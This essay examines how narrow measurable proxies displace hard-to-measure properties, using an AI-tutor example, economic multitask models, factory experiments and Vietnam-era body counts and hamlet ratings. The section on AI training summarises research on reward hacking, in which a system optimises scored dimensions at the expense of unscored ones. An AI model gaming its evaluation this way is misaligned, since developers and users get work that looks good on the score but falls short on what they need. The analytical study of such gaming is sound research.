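# How measurable proxies crowd out hard-to-measure properties in AI evaluation

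## Properties, proxies and the ways one displaces the other

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it and what harm its use might cause. Developers evaluate a system before releasing it, and buyers evaluate it before paying for it. Most of their questions are broad, such as whether the system writes usable code, gives honest answers and is safe for the public to use. To answer these questions, they mostly have narrow measurements, such as the number of software tests its code passed or the share of quiz questions it got right.

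A *property* is whatever an evaluator wants to know about a system, and a *proxy* is a narrower quantity that the evaluator measures instead. Nearly all evaluation uses proxies, and there is nothing wrong with that. But a proxy *crowds out* a property when measuring the proxy leads people to stop looking at the property, stop working on it, or stop giving it weight in their decisions.

Suppose a school is choosing an AI mathematics tutor and wants its pupils to be able to work through problems alone by the end of the year. The supplier reports that its tutor answers 94% of 500 curriculum questions correctly. The property is the tutor's effect on pupils' ability to work unaided, and the proxy is the tutor's score on those questions. The two are related, since a tutor that gets its algebra wrong will not teach pupils much. But a tutor can also score 94% by handing over finished answers, and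 pupils who copy them may learn very little.

### Benchmarks and construct validity

The 500 questions and the rule that an answer counts as correct if it matches the key make up a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", its word for the property. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

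*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the property a benchmark is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can check a personality score against the personality itself. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. The tutor's 94% strongly supports "this tutor answers curriculum questions correctly" but gives almost no support to "this tutor makes pupils independent". Similarly, Bean and colleagues find GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning at large. They also give an example of validity being lost unnoticed. Some benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, an exam that students sit without calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how it does with larger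 numbers.

How would anyone check? *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) goes back to two criteria from measurement theory. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same capability should give scores that rise and fall together (convergent validity), and that agreement should stay reasonably local, so that a mathematics benchmark does not correlate just as strongly with everything else (discriminant validity). The simplest model that expresses both is the latent factor model, in which each observed score is a weighted sum of hidden capabilities plus noise:

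$$x_i = \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{ik} f_k + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on benchmark $i$, the $f$'s are the $k$ hidden capabilities, the $\lambda$'s are weights, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise. There have to be more benchmarks than capabilities. For the tutor, let $f_1$ be accuracy in mathematics and $f_2$ the ability to build independence. The 500-question test puts a large weight on $f_1$ and a weight near zero on $f_2$. The supplier can shrink the sampling noise by adding questions, but more questions of the same kind will not change the weight on $f_2$.

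Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. The sample covers peer-reviewed conference papers and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. Still, the coding error would have to be very large for nearly all of the articles to have presented such evidence.

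### Why evaluators count

There are good reasons to use a number, most obviously that it is quick to get. Once the school has an answer key, scoring a new version of the tutor takes minutes, whereas seeing what pupils can do after a term with it takes a term, and by then the supplier may have shipped another version. A score is also repeatable, since two schools that run the same test on the same tutor should get roughly the same result. Finally, scores of 94 and 91 are easier to compare than two teachers' written impressions of two tutors, because the scores share a scale.

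Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings. They note that multiple-choice answers are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, while free text is more realistic but costs more to grade. Reiter, in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complains that people who test coding ability often pick a simpler and less meaningful benchmark because the better one is expensive to run.

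Numbers are also hard to dispute. If a teacher reports that an AI tutor is making pupils lazy, a colleague can reply that she never liked computers, but nobody can say that about an answer key. This protects decisions from favouritism and from whoever talks loudest in the meeting, as critics of measurement mostly accept. The historian Jerry Muller, who coined the phrase "metric fixation" for an excessive faith in such figures, says in his preface to *The Tyranny of Metrics* that the book is not about the evils of measuring human performance. But relying on numbers also makes it harder for a teacher to change a decision when her objection is right.

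### The McNamara fallacy

The best-known statement of what can go wrong belongs to Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher. He named the fallacy after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense who tried to follow the Vietnam War through statistics such as counts of enemy dead. Yankelovich described four steps:

1. People measure whatever is easy to measure. He had no objection to this as far as it goes.
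2. They disregard what they cannot easily measure, or else give it an arbitrary number, which he thought artificial and misleading.
3. They presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. He called this blindness.
4. They say that it does not exist. He called this suicide.

Sources disagree about where the passage first appeared. Stavrow, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, credits a 1972 text called "Corporate Priorities", while Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* credits a 1971 article in the trade magazine *Sales Management*. The earliest version appears to be Yankelovich's speech "The New Odds", given to a conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971, a month before the magazine article. A university archive supports that date, as Zornow (1971), in *The Meaning of Marketing*, addressed the same club on the same day. So the passage began as advice to marketing people,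 and Yankelovich praised McNamara's methods before criticizing their overly literal use.

In the school, the first step is the 500-question test. At the second, the purchasing form has a box for "promotes independence", and someone enters 3 out of 5 because the box can't be left blank. At the third, the head of mathematics reasons that if independence mattered, there would be a test for it by now. At the fourth, the supplier tells the school that "independence" just means getting the answers right.

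The argument depends on its third step, which is a bad inference. How hard a property is to measure depends on the instruments and the budget, and has no obvious connection with how much the property matters. A weaker version of the step deserves to be taken seriously. If nobody has managed to measure a property, perhaps nobody has said clearly what it is, and asking for a measure is a fair way to expose that. Among benchmarks that defined their phenomenon at all, for example, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. But a vague definition is a reason to sharpen the definition, not to give the property zero weight, which is what the third step does in practice.

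Yankelovich offered the sequence as an observation, without data. Few people would openly state the fourth step, but the third is easier to find. Reiter reports that a journalist suggested to him that abilities outside the standard benchmarks are less interesting and important, giving the improved emotional sensitivity of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Reiter suspected the journalist was exaggerating to provoke him, but he took the danger seriously because he works on AI that supports patients and has repeatedly seen language models produce text that would upset them.

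### Attention, effort and decision

A proxy can displace a property in more than one way, and a fix for one kind of displacement may not work for another.

A proxy can displace a property by drawing attention away from it. The school puts the tutor's score on a dashboard, which staff review at their weekly meeting. The dashboard doesn't include unaided work, so staff don't discuss it, though nobody has decided it is unimportant. By spring, none of them could answer a parent who asked about it. Reiter describes a similar loop in AI research, where he tried and failed to get support for benchmarks of emotional appropriateness. Because there is little interest in such benchmarks, people treat the ability as less important, which further reduces interest in building one. This is one researcher's experience, and he had a project to fund, but the loop is plausible and doesn't require bad faith.

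A proxy can crowd out a property by drawing effort away from it. Suppose the supplier's engineers have a month to spend either on the tutor's remaining algebra mistakes or on getting it to offer a hint and hold back the solution. Fixing the algebra raises the score above 94%. Work on hints doesn't raise the score and may even lower it, because a reply that ends in a question to the pupil has no final answer for the scoring program to match. The algebra work will look better in the quarterly report, so the engineers may choose it even if they care a good deal about independence. Economists have a formal model of this shift in effort.

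In the decision route, someone has observed the hard-to-measure property. A teacher who piloted the tutor writes a memo telling the purchasing committee that her pupils stall as soon as she switches it off. The committee reads the memo, but it also has a table in which this tutor scores 94% and a rival scores 91%. No member can say how many percentage points the memo should count for, so the committee treats it as a tie-breaker, and since there is no tie, the memo does not affect the outcome. More testing would not have helped, because the committee already had the information but had no way to weigh it against the scores.

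These routes can operate separately. For example, a supplier with strong views on teaching might work on hints all year while the school looks only at the score. They can also reinforce one another, since a committee receives few warnings about a property that nobody examines.

### Measurement error, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Plain measurement error is the related problem that is easiest to distinguish from displacement. Suppose the tutor's real accuracy is 97%, but the report gives 94% because the scoring program rejects 0.5 when the answer key has ½. Fixing the program corrects the figure, but the school learns nothing new about its pupils' independence.

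Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, whose first-person account appears in a repost titled *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks wanted a measure of the money supply to guide their policy, and each tended to choose the one that had tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He meant it as a throwaway line based on limited observation. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

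Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, restricts the law to regularities that are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, which excludes spurious correlations. The tutor example is therefore a Goodhart case only if it begins with a real correlation. Suppose that for some years the tutors with higher scores did produce more independent pupils, because the suppliers careful enough to get the answers right also wrote patient explanations. The education authority notices this and starts to pay suppliers by score. The suppliers then cut the explanations and drill the answers, so scores rise and the correlation disappears.

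Crowding out can happen without that history. In the original example, nobody had established a link between the score and independence, and the staff meeting would have neglected unaided work even if no supplier had ever tried to raise its score. Crowding out does overlap with Goodhart's law, since moving effort to the scored part of a job is one way to weaken a good correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the name covers several distinct failures caused by optimising too hard on a metric. The two ideas differ most clearly when it comes to attention and decisions, because there a property can be neglected while the proxy works as well as before.

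Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. He gives the example of an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on that test. Something similar would happen with the tutor if a supplier got hold of the 500 questions and loaded the answers, or if a school that wanted a good ranking had its pupils practise only the kinds of question on the list. In both cases, someone distorts the indicator or the teaching because of the rewards tied to the score. Crowding out can also happen even when the questions stay secret and everyone is honest.

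### When the proxy is accurate

Suppose the test had none of these faults. The 500 questions are a fair sample of the curriculum, the scoring program makes no mistakes, no supplier has seen the test, and the tutors are as accurate in the classroom as they are on the test. Tutor A gets 94% and tutor B gets 91%. Suppose also that after a term, pupils who had used A would average 52% on a test taken without the software, and those who had used B would average 63%. The school never ran that second test, so it buys A.

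Measuring the proxy more precisely makes this worse. With 500 questions, the three-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples, so a sceptic on the committee could still attribute it to luck and ask for other evidence. With 5,000 questions, the same gap would be about 5.7 standard errors, and luck would no longer be a plausible explanation. The more accurate score would give the committee a stronger case for choosing the tutor that helps its pupils less.

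Construct validity concerns whether a score supports a particular claim. The score was never a valid measure of a good tutor, but that would be a construct validity problem only if the committee had claimed it was. The committee recorded in its minutes only that A answers more curriculum questions correctly than B, which is true and which the benchmark supports. A validity reviewer would find nothing to correct in the minutes, which don't mention unaided work because nobody made a claim about it.

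## Why effort moves to whatever is scored

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard economic model of choices like the one the tutor supplier's engineers faced between algebra and hints. They wanted to explain why so many employment contracts offer a fixed wage, when existing theory implied that employers should tie pay to output much more often than they do.

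One of their examples is the controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Both groups could be right, but a model with only one task cannot represent the opponents' argument.

### The multitask model

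The model has a *principal*, who wants work done, and an *agent*, who does it. In the running example, these are the school and the supplier. The agent chooses how much effort to put into a task that the principal can score ($t_1$) and one that the principal can't ($t_2$). This effort costs the agent $C(t_1, t_2)$ and gives the principal a benefit of $B(t_1, t_2)$. The principal observes only a score, which equals $t_1$ plus random noise, and pays the agent a fixed sum plus $\alpha$ per point.

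Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent will do some of the unscored work anyway, as most teachers teach some thinking skills without a bonus for it. In the model, effort is pleasant up to a point and costly after that. The agent therefore adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of a little more effort on the scored and the unscored task. When the principal raises $\alpha$, the agent does more scored work. The effect on unscored work depends on $C_{12}$, which is how much extra scored work changes $C_2$. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are *substitutes*. An engineer who has spent all day on algebra finds another hour on hints harder than usual, so she cuts back on hints until $C_2$ is zero again. Each extra unit of scored work reduces unscored work by $C_{12}/C_{22}$, where $C_{22}$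 is how fast $C_2$ rises with unscored work. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are *complements*, and unscored work increases too.

### A simplified version with numbers

A simplified version of the model leaves out the noise and picks a specific cost function. Let $a$ be the supplier's effort on accuracy, which the school scores, and $b$ its effort on hints, which the school doesn't. The supplier earns $w$ for each unit of $a$ and has its own concern $m$ for each unit of $b$, so it chooses $a$ and $b$ to maximise

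$$wa + mb - \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) - kab$$

The number $k$ plays the part of $C_{12}$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $w = a + kb$ and $m = b + ka$. For $k$ between −1 and 1, and as long as neither effort comes out negative, the solution is

$$a = \frac{w - km}{1 - k^2}, \qquad b = \frac{m - kw}{1 - k^2}$$

With $m = 1$, the supplier's choices of $a$ and $b$ are as follows:

| Reward $w$ | Substitutes ($k = 0.5$) | Independent ($k = 0$) | Complements ($k = -0.5$) |
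|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.33, 0.33 | 1.5, 1 | 2.67, 2.33 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 3.33, 2.67 |

When the tasks are substitutes, doubling the reward eliminates the work on hints. When they are independent, as when separate teams with separate budgets do them, the reward doesn't reduce the work on hints. When they are complements, the reward increases it. This could happen if the engineers built a component that works through each problem step by step, since it would catch algebra mistakes and supply material for hints.

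In the substitutes column, the supplier works harder as total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67 to 2. Whether the school loses depends on whether accuracy can replace hints. If the school valued the sum $a + b$, it would be 50% better off at $w = 2$ than at $w = 1$. If it valued only the smaller of the two, the value it gets would fall from 0.67 to zero. The second case seems closer to the truth for a tutor, since pupils need both accuracy and hints.

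The supplier's own concern for hints, $m$, protects them only partly. A supplier with a higher $m$ starts out doing more work on hints, but with $k = 0.5$ each extra unit of the reward $w$ still removes 0.67 units of that work, $b$, whatever $m$ is. The work on hints reaches zero when $w = m/k$, so if the supplier cares twice as much, it takes twice the reward to make it stop working on hints.

### Why the best reward is weaker

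So how strong should the reward be? Holmstrom and Milgrom look for the $\alpha$ that maximises the joint surplus, meaning the principal's benefit minus the agent's cost and the burden of risky pay. For the teacher it is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more scored and unscored work, $C_{11}$ is how fast the cost of scored work climbs, $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In the numerator, a unit of scored work brings in $B_1$ but displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of unscored work, each worth $B_2$. The denominator lowers the reward further when the score is noisy, because a noisy score makes the agent's income a gamble.

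With a perfectly accurate score, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the denominator is 1, but the loss in the numerator remains. Suppose a unit of accuracy is worth 1.5 to the school and a unit of hints 1. In the simplified version, the best reward is then $1.5 - k$, which is 1.5 for independent tasks, 1 for the substitutes in the table and 2 for the complements. If the school ignored the hints and paid the full 1.5 to the supplier whose tasks are substitutes, the joint surplus would fall from 1.67 to 1.5, and a better test of accuracy would not recover the difference.

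In some cases the best reward is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss home remodelling, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The finishing date is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail aren't. They assume that the builder's cost depends only on total effort, that the builder will do some work without a bonus, and that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for speed would then draw all the builder's attention to speed, so the customer does best to pay a fixed price. This is an extreme case, with $k = 1$ in the simplified cost function. Weaker substitution usually makes the best bonus smaller rather than zero.

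If nobody can score a task, an employer in this model can still encourage it by reducing the rewards for the task that competes with it, or by giving the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, where tasks are separable, the employer does better by giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. They acknowledge that this may not work for speed and care in making the same object. Separating the tasks would also be difficult for the tutor, since accuracy and patience have to appear in the same reply.

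### Tests on factory workers

Most of the early support for the model came from patterns in how firms pay people. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the most direct test, a field experiment in five Chinese factories between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers packed or assembled parts for clocks, alarms and GPS devices and didn't know they were in an experiment. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the units for quality and kept no record of who had made them, so workers had little reason to fear being caught for careless work. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit and trace it to its maker.

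After a baseline period, half of the workers, chosen at random, received a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The others received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The two groups swapped in the next round. The target was on average 24% above baseline output, and the bonus added roughly 40% to base pay.

Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The raw data show a smaller increase in defects, from 1.2% of all possible mistakes in the letter rounds to 1.6% in the bonus rounds, which falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The 72.4% estimate comes from comparing the logarithms of each worker's defect rates. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the researchers added a tiny constant before taking logarithms, though they report that its size doesn't affect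 the results. Output minus defects still rose with the bonus. A factory that can throw away a badly packed clock and lose only the clock would therefore be better off with the bonus, but a factory whose defects reach customers might not be.

The effect also depended on how the factory already paid its workers. The bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0% among workers on a flat hourly wage. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7% and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could. The researchers did not assign base pay at random, so other differences between the factories may be responsible. If their explanation is right, a test of a new metric may find little harm because people were already working towards a similar one, which may have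 damaged quality earlier.

Several other studies go against the simple prediction. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, experiments in Kenya and India that paid teachers for their pupils' results found gains in the rewarded outcomes and no harm to others, contrary to what opponents of test-based pay feared. When a journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they sent their reports sooner and the quality of their recommendations to the editor did not suffer, although their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. An earlier experiment in one of the same Chinese factories found no loss of quality from a quantity bonus when managers could observe quality.

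Hong and colleagues think the difference is often whether bad work is visible. People who expect their boss to notice it have a reason to keep quality up even if no bonus depends on it. This explanation fits the referees and the earlier factory experiment well. The teachers' tasks may be complements, since a teacher who turns up more often or prepares better lessons helps pupils with everything. Together, the experiments support the model's mechanism, but they give no reason to expect a large loss every time someone attaches a reward to a number.

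### An optimiser with no concern of its own

The factory workers brought some concern for quality to the job, but an AI system trained on a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, may have no concern for what the function leaves out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of such systems to people who write contracts, because both must put what they want into terms that leave part of it out.

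*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when leaving something out of a proxy is disastrous. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as far as it can. If this process converges, every omitted attribute falls to its lowest possible value. That may not be a disaster, because the gains in the included attributes may outweigh the losses.

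Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster, whichever attributes the person puts in the proxy:

- For any level of value, the set of feasible states that are at least that good is compact, which here means that nobody can move indefinitely in any direction without reaching a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

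If both conditions hold, fully optimising the proxy lowers true value without limit. This is because the robot can keep raising the scored attributes only by lowering others, and eventually each further gain adds less value than the accompanying loss removes.

A simpler example shows how much the compactness condition matters. Two attributes start at $a = b = 0$, with the constraints that $a + b \le 0$ and $b$ cannot fall below $-F$. The proxy measures only $a$, so the robot moves to $a = F$ and $b = -F$. If true value is $-e^{-a} - e^{-b}$, each further gain in an attribute adds less value and each further loss removes more. Value then falls from −2 to about −20 if $F$ is 3, −148 if $F$ is 5 and −22,026 if $F$ is 10. If true value is instead $a + b$, it stays at zero for every $F$, because each unit of $a$ makes up for a lost unit of $b$. As in the tutor example, the harm depends on whether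 one attribute can replace the other.

Diminishing returns are common, so it is often reasonable to assume that more of one good thing can't make up for ever greater losses of another. The assumption that the omitted attribute can keep falling is more doubtful. A pupil can't be less independent than completely dependent, for example, so the loss may be large but has a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration, a recommender system with four attributes and two of them in the proxy, also has a limit. Value is the sum of the attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives the best possible value, 20. Optimising the proxy completely reduces the neglected attributes to zero and gives a value of about 14.1, a loss of 29%.

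The theorem also requires a robot that never stops optimising and a person who never changes the proxy. Real developers do stop optimising and change proxies, though sometimes too late. In the recommender illustration, value rises at first and falls only with further optimisation, so stopping early would have been worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can also gain by updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the person's reactions. The theorem also assumes that raising any attribute uses up resources, which excludes the complements in the table above. It is best read as a warning about strong optimisation of a fixed and incomplete target, and it doesn't apply directly to a school that looks at a score once and buys a tutor.

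### The multitask model in AI training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model directly to AI. The principal is the developer, the agent is the AI system, and the score comes from whatever evaluates its output, such as human raters or a program that runs tests on its code. Quality has $N$ dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. The system behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight that mixes the evaluation's weight $r_i$ with the developer's true weight $w_i$:

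$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i \ \text{ if scored}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda) w_i \ \text{ if not}$$

The share of the system's behaviour that the evaluation drives is $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1. The remaining share, $1-\lambda$, reflects what the system has absorbed of the developer's real aims and corresponds to $m$ in the supplier's case. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. They prove that the system never puts more effort into an unscored dimension than the developer would want, and that under fairly mild conditions it puts in strictly less.

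This result depends heavily on the assumption that the system has a fixed budget of effort, so anything it adds to one dimension must come out of another. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on reasoning, for example, might improve accuracy and coherence together, which would reduce the distortion. They still expect some loss as long as part of what matters is not closely tied to anything scored.

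They also propose a distortion index, $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which a developer could calculate before release. The index is lowest for unscored dimensions, so it is a reasonable way to find the properties most at risk. But their claim that a scored dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1 is wrong. Suppose that three dimensions matter equally, $\lambda$ is 0.5, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation gives weights of 5 and 1.1 to two of the dimensions and ignores the third. The dimension with weight 1.1 has an index of 1.05, but it receives about 11% of the budget when it should receive a third, because the dimension with weight 5 takes 87%. A property can therefore be scored, with slightly more weight than it deserves, and still lose effort to a more heavily weighted one.

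A proxy can mislead even when it includes the final goal. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system can pursue a goal with a large reward or stay at an intermediate step that is useful only for reaching that goal. If the proxy gives the step even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the system earns more on average by staying there, because after each visit to the goal it spends a very long time in an ordinary state.

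Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. If the evaluation budget doesn't keep up, the share of quality that it covers shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang treat every interaction as a separate dimension, but in practice many pairs may hardly matter and one good test may cover several. Their paper is purely theoretical, but it proposes an experiment that would give the same model more and more tools and measure its quality on properties that the evaluation leaves out.

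## Vietnam: body counts and the Hamlet Evaluation System

In the Second World War, American commanders could judge much of their progress from a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, starts with the Normandy landings of June 1944 as a comparison. The Allies ended the first day far short of their objectives, but within three weeks the Americans had linked their two beachheads and captured the port of Cherbourg. Commanders also counted the troops they had landed and the Germans they had killed or captured. Those counts were easy to interpret because killing Germans and taking ground both led towards victory.

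The map was much less useful in South Vietnam, where American ground combat units arrived in 1965. They fought North Vietnamese army units and the Viet Cong, southern communist insurgents who drew much of their power from a political organisation in the villages. There was no front line, and American troops could occupy ground without learning whether the Saigon government controlled the people living there, or would still control them after the troops left.

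Commanders therefore needed other indicators. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, goals for the year. He was to increase the share of the population living in secure areas, deny the Viet Cong more of its bases and pacify the most important districts, which meant bringing them under the government's control. He was also to wear down the enemy's forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field.

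### The body count

The body count was the number of enemy dead that American units reported after fighting, and it served as a proxy for progress towards the last of these goals. But the goal compares two quantities, and the count covers only one of them. If the enemy starts a month with $F_0$ soldiers, gains $r$ and loses $d$, it ends the month with

$$F_1 = F_0 + r - d$$

A body count estimates most of $d$ and gives no information about $r$. Suppose a force of 50,000 loses 3,000 men a month, all of them killed, and gains 3,500. After a year, the reports will correctly show 36,000 enemy dead, but the force will have grown to 56,000.

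Even a perfect measure of attrition would have covered only part of what Westmoreland had to do. He planned for his troops to break the enemy's large units first and for the main effort at pacification to follow. Daddis illustrates the results with Operation Attleboro, a campaign northwest of Saigon in the autumn of 1966. Eighteen American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions took part, and aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. In one phase, the Americans inflicted 170 casualties and had one man killed and 23 wounded. The general who took charge of the battle was extremely satisfied, but Daddis considers such gains short-lived. In his view, the Americans were so preoccupied with finding and destroying enemy formations that they overlooked the Viet Cong's political organisation in the villages.

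This looks like the multitask model, with attrition as the scored task and pacification as the unscored one, though the body count may not have caused the neglect of pacification. Daddis traces the emphasis on attrition to the Second World War and Korea, after which many American commanders saw destroying the enemy's forces as a necessary first step. A commander who believes this will count bodies because of his strategy, and would probably follow the same strategy without the count. The count could still make the strategy harder to question, since a large battle would usually produce a favourable figure and work in the villages produced no comparable one.

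### How a hamlet got its grade

McNamara also wanted a measure of pacification, and at his request the American mission in Saigon set up the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) in January 1967. A hamlet is a small rural settlement, and several hamlets make up a village. The US National Archives' guide to the surviving computer files, *List of Scanned Documentation*, lists 151,814 main records for 1967. Each record covers one hamlet or village for one month, so that is more than 12,000 places a month.

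The grades came from district advisers, American officers who each worked alongside a South Vietnamese district chief. Every month, an adviser had to grade each hamlet in his district on eighteen indicators, three for each of six factors: Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, the hamlet's defences, government administration, social services and economic improvement. For each indicator, he chose the closest match from a row of descriptions running from E, the worst, to A, the best. He also filled in a list of problems, such as corrupt officials, refugees and bad roads. American staff at the provincial level reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where staff entered them into a computer.

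Most of what is known about how advisers rated hamlets comes from *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), a test of the system that the US Army commissioned from a private research company. The research teams visited 40 districts in 1967. The advisers spent an average of 12.3 hours a month on the ratings and related paperwork, though one spent 45 minutes and another 40 hours. An adviser who spent the average time on 40 hamlets would have had about 18 minutes for each.

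Suppose an adviser is grading a hamlet of 1,200 people in the Mekong Delta. There have been no attacks for some time, but he suspects that the Viet Cong still has organisers there. The hamlet has no clinic, although there is a good government medical station five kilometres away, an easy ride on a motor scooter. The worksheet mentions only visits by medical teams, and there have been none, so he enters an E. The children attend a good Catholic school, but the education indicator seems to require a government one, so he enters a D. His full set of grades is as follows, with points from 5 for an A to 1 for an E:

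| Factor | Grades on its three indicators | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong military activity | B, B, B | 12 |
| Viet Cong political activity | B, C, C | 10 |
| Hamlet defences | B, B, B | 12 |
| Government administration | B, C, C | 10 |
| Social services | E, D, C | 6 |
| Economic improvement | C, C, C | 9 |

Pool and colleagues averaged the grades on this point scale for their comparisons. Here the average is 59 divided by 18, or 3.28, which is closest to a C.

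The hamlet is hypothetical, but advisers described both difficulties in interviews. Some advisers mistakenly entered an E for medical services in this situation. A separate set of guidelines allowed a higher grade if people could reach a permanent government facility, but the guidelines were long and some advisers relied on the worksheet alone. The problem with private schools was a gap in the system itself. If the adviser had been able to enter a B for both indicators, the average would have been 3.56, which is closer to a B, and the hamlet's grade would have risen by a letter without any change in the hamlet.

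Averaging also hides differences between hamlets. One hamlet might get a B on all nine indicators of Viet Cong activity and local defence, and a D on the nine for government, services and the economy. Another might have the opposite grades. Both average 3, although the first needs a clinic and the second needs protection from attack.

The archived files include totals of hamlets and their populations for each province, each military region and the whole country. The 1,200 people in the Delta hamlet would therefore count towards the national population in C hamlets, along with everyone in the two hamlets that average 3. A reader in Washington could see how many people lived in hamlets with each grade, but not why each hamlet had received its grade.

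Later versions of the system, covering July 1969 onward, recorded answers to separate questions and used models to convert them into scores. They produced a record for every month, but advisers answered some questions only once a quarter. The system repeated those answers in the months between, so some of the apparent stability from month to month came from the repetition.

### Comparing the grades with other people's judgements

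Pool and colleagues were careful to say that they were testing the system's reliability and could not prove its validity, because nobody had a true measure of pacification to compare it with. Instead, they checked whether other people saw the hamlets in the same way as the advisers. Teams of students from Saigon interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets, and the researchers converted the answers into grades on the system's own scale. The researchers also made a third set of grades, using their own judgement of the interviews. The correlations with the advisers' grades were as follows, where 1 would mean that two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated:

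| Source of the other grades | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | not available | not available |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The study nevertheless concluded that the system was "basically sound" nationally and down to the district level. It found the security grades reasonably reliable for following trends but did not recommend relying on single indicators in single hamlets. One reason for its conclusion was that average grades from different sources were often within one letter of each other. Advisers' and villagers' grades were that close in 68.9% of hamlets. But most hamlets had middling grades, so chance alone would have produced agreement this close in 66.8% of hamlets, by the researchers' calculation. The difference of 2.1 percentage points is very weak evidence that advisers and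 villagers were seeing the same thing.

The correlation of 0.07 probably makes the system look worse than it was. Interviewers couldn't safely visit hamlets graded E or controlled by the Viet Cong, and leaving out the worst cases usually lowers a correlation. The villagers' grades were also noisy because they came from only five to seven people per hamlet.

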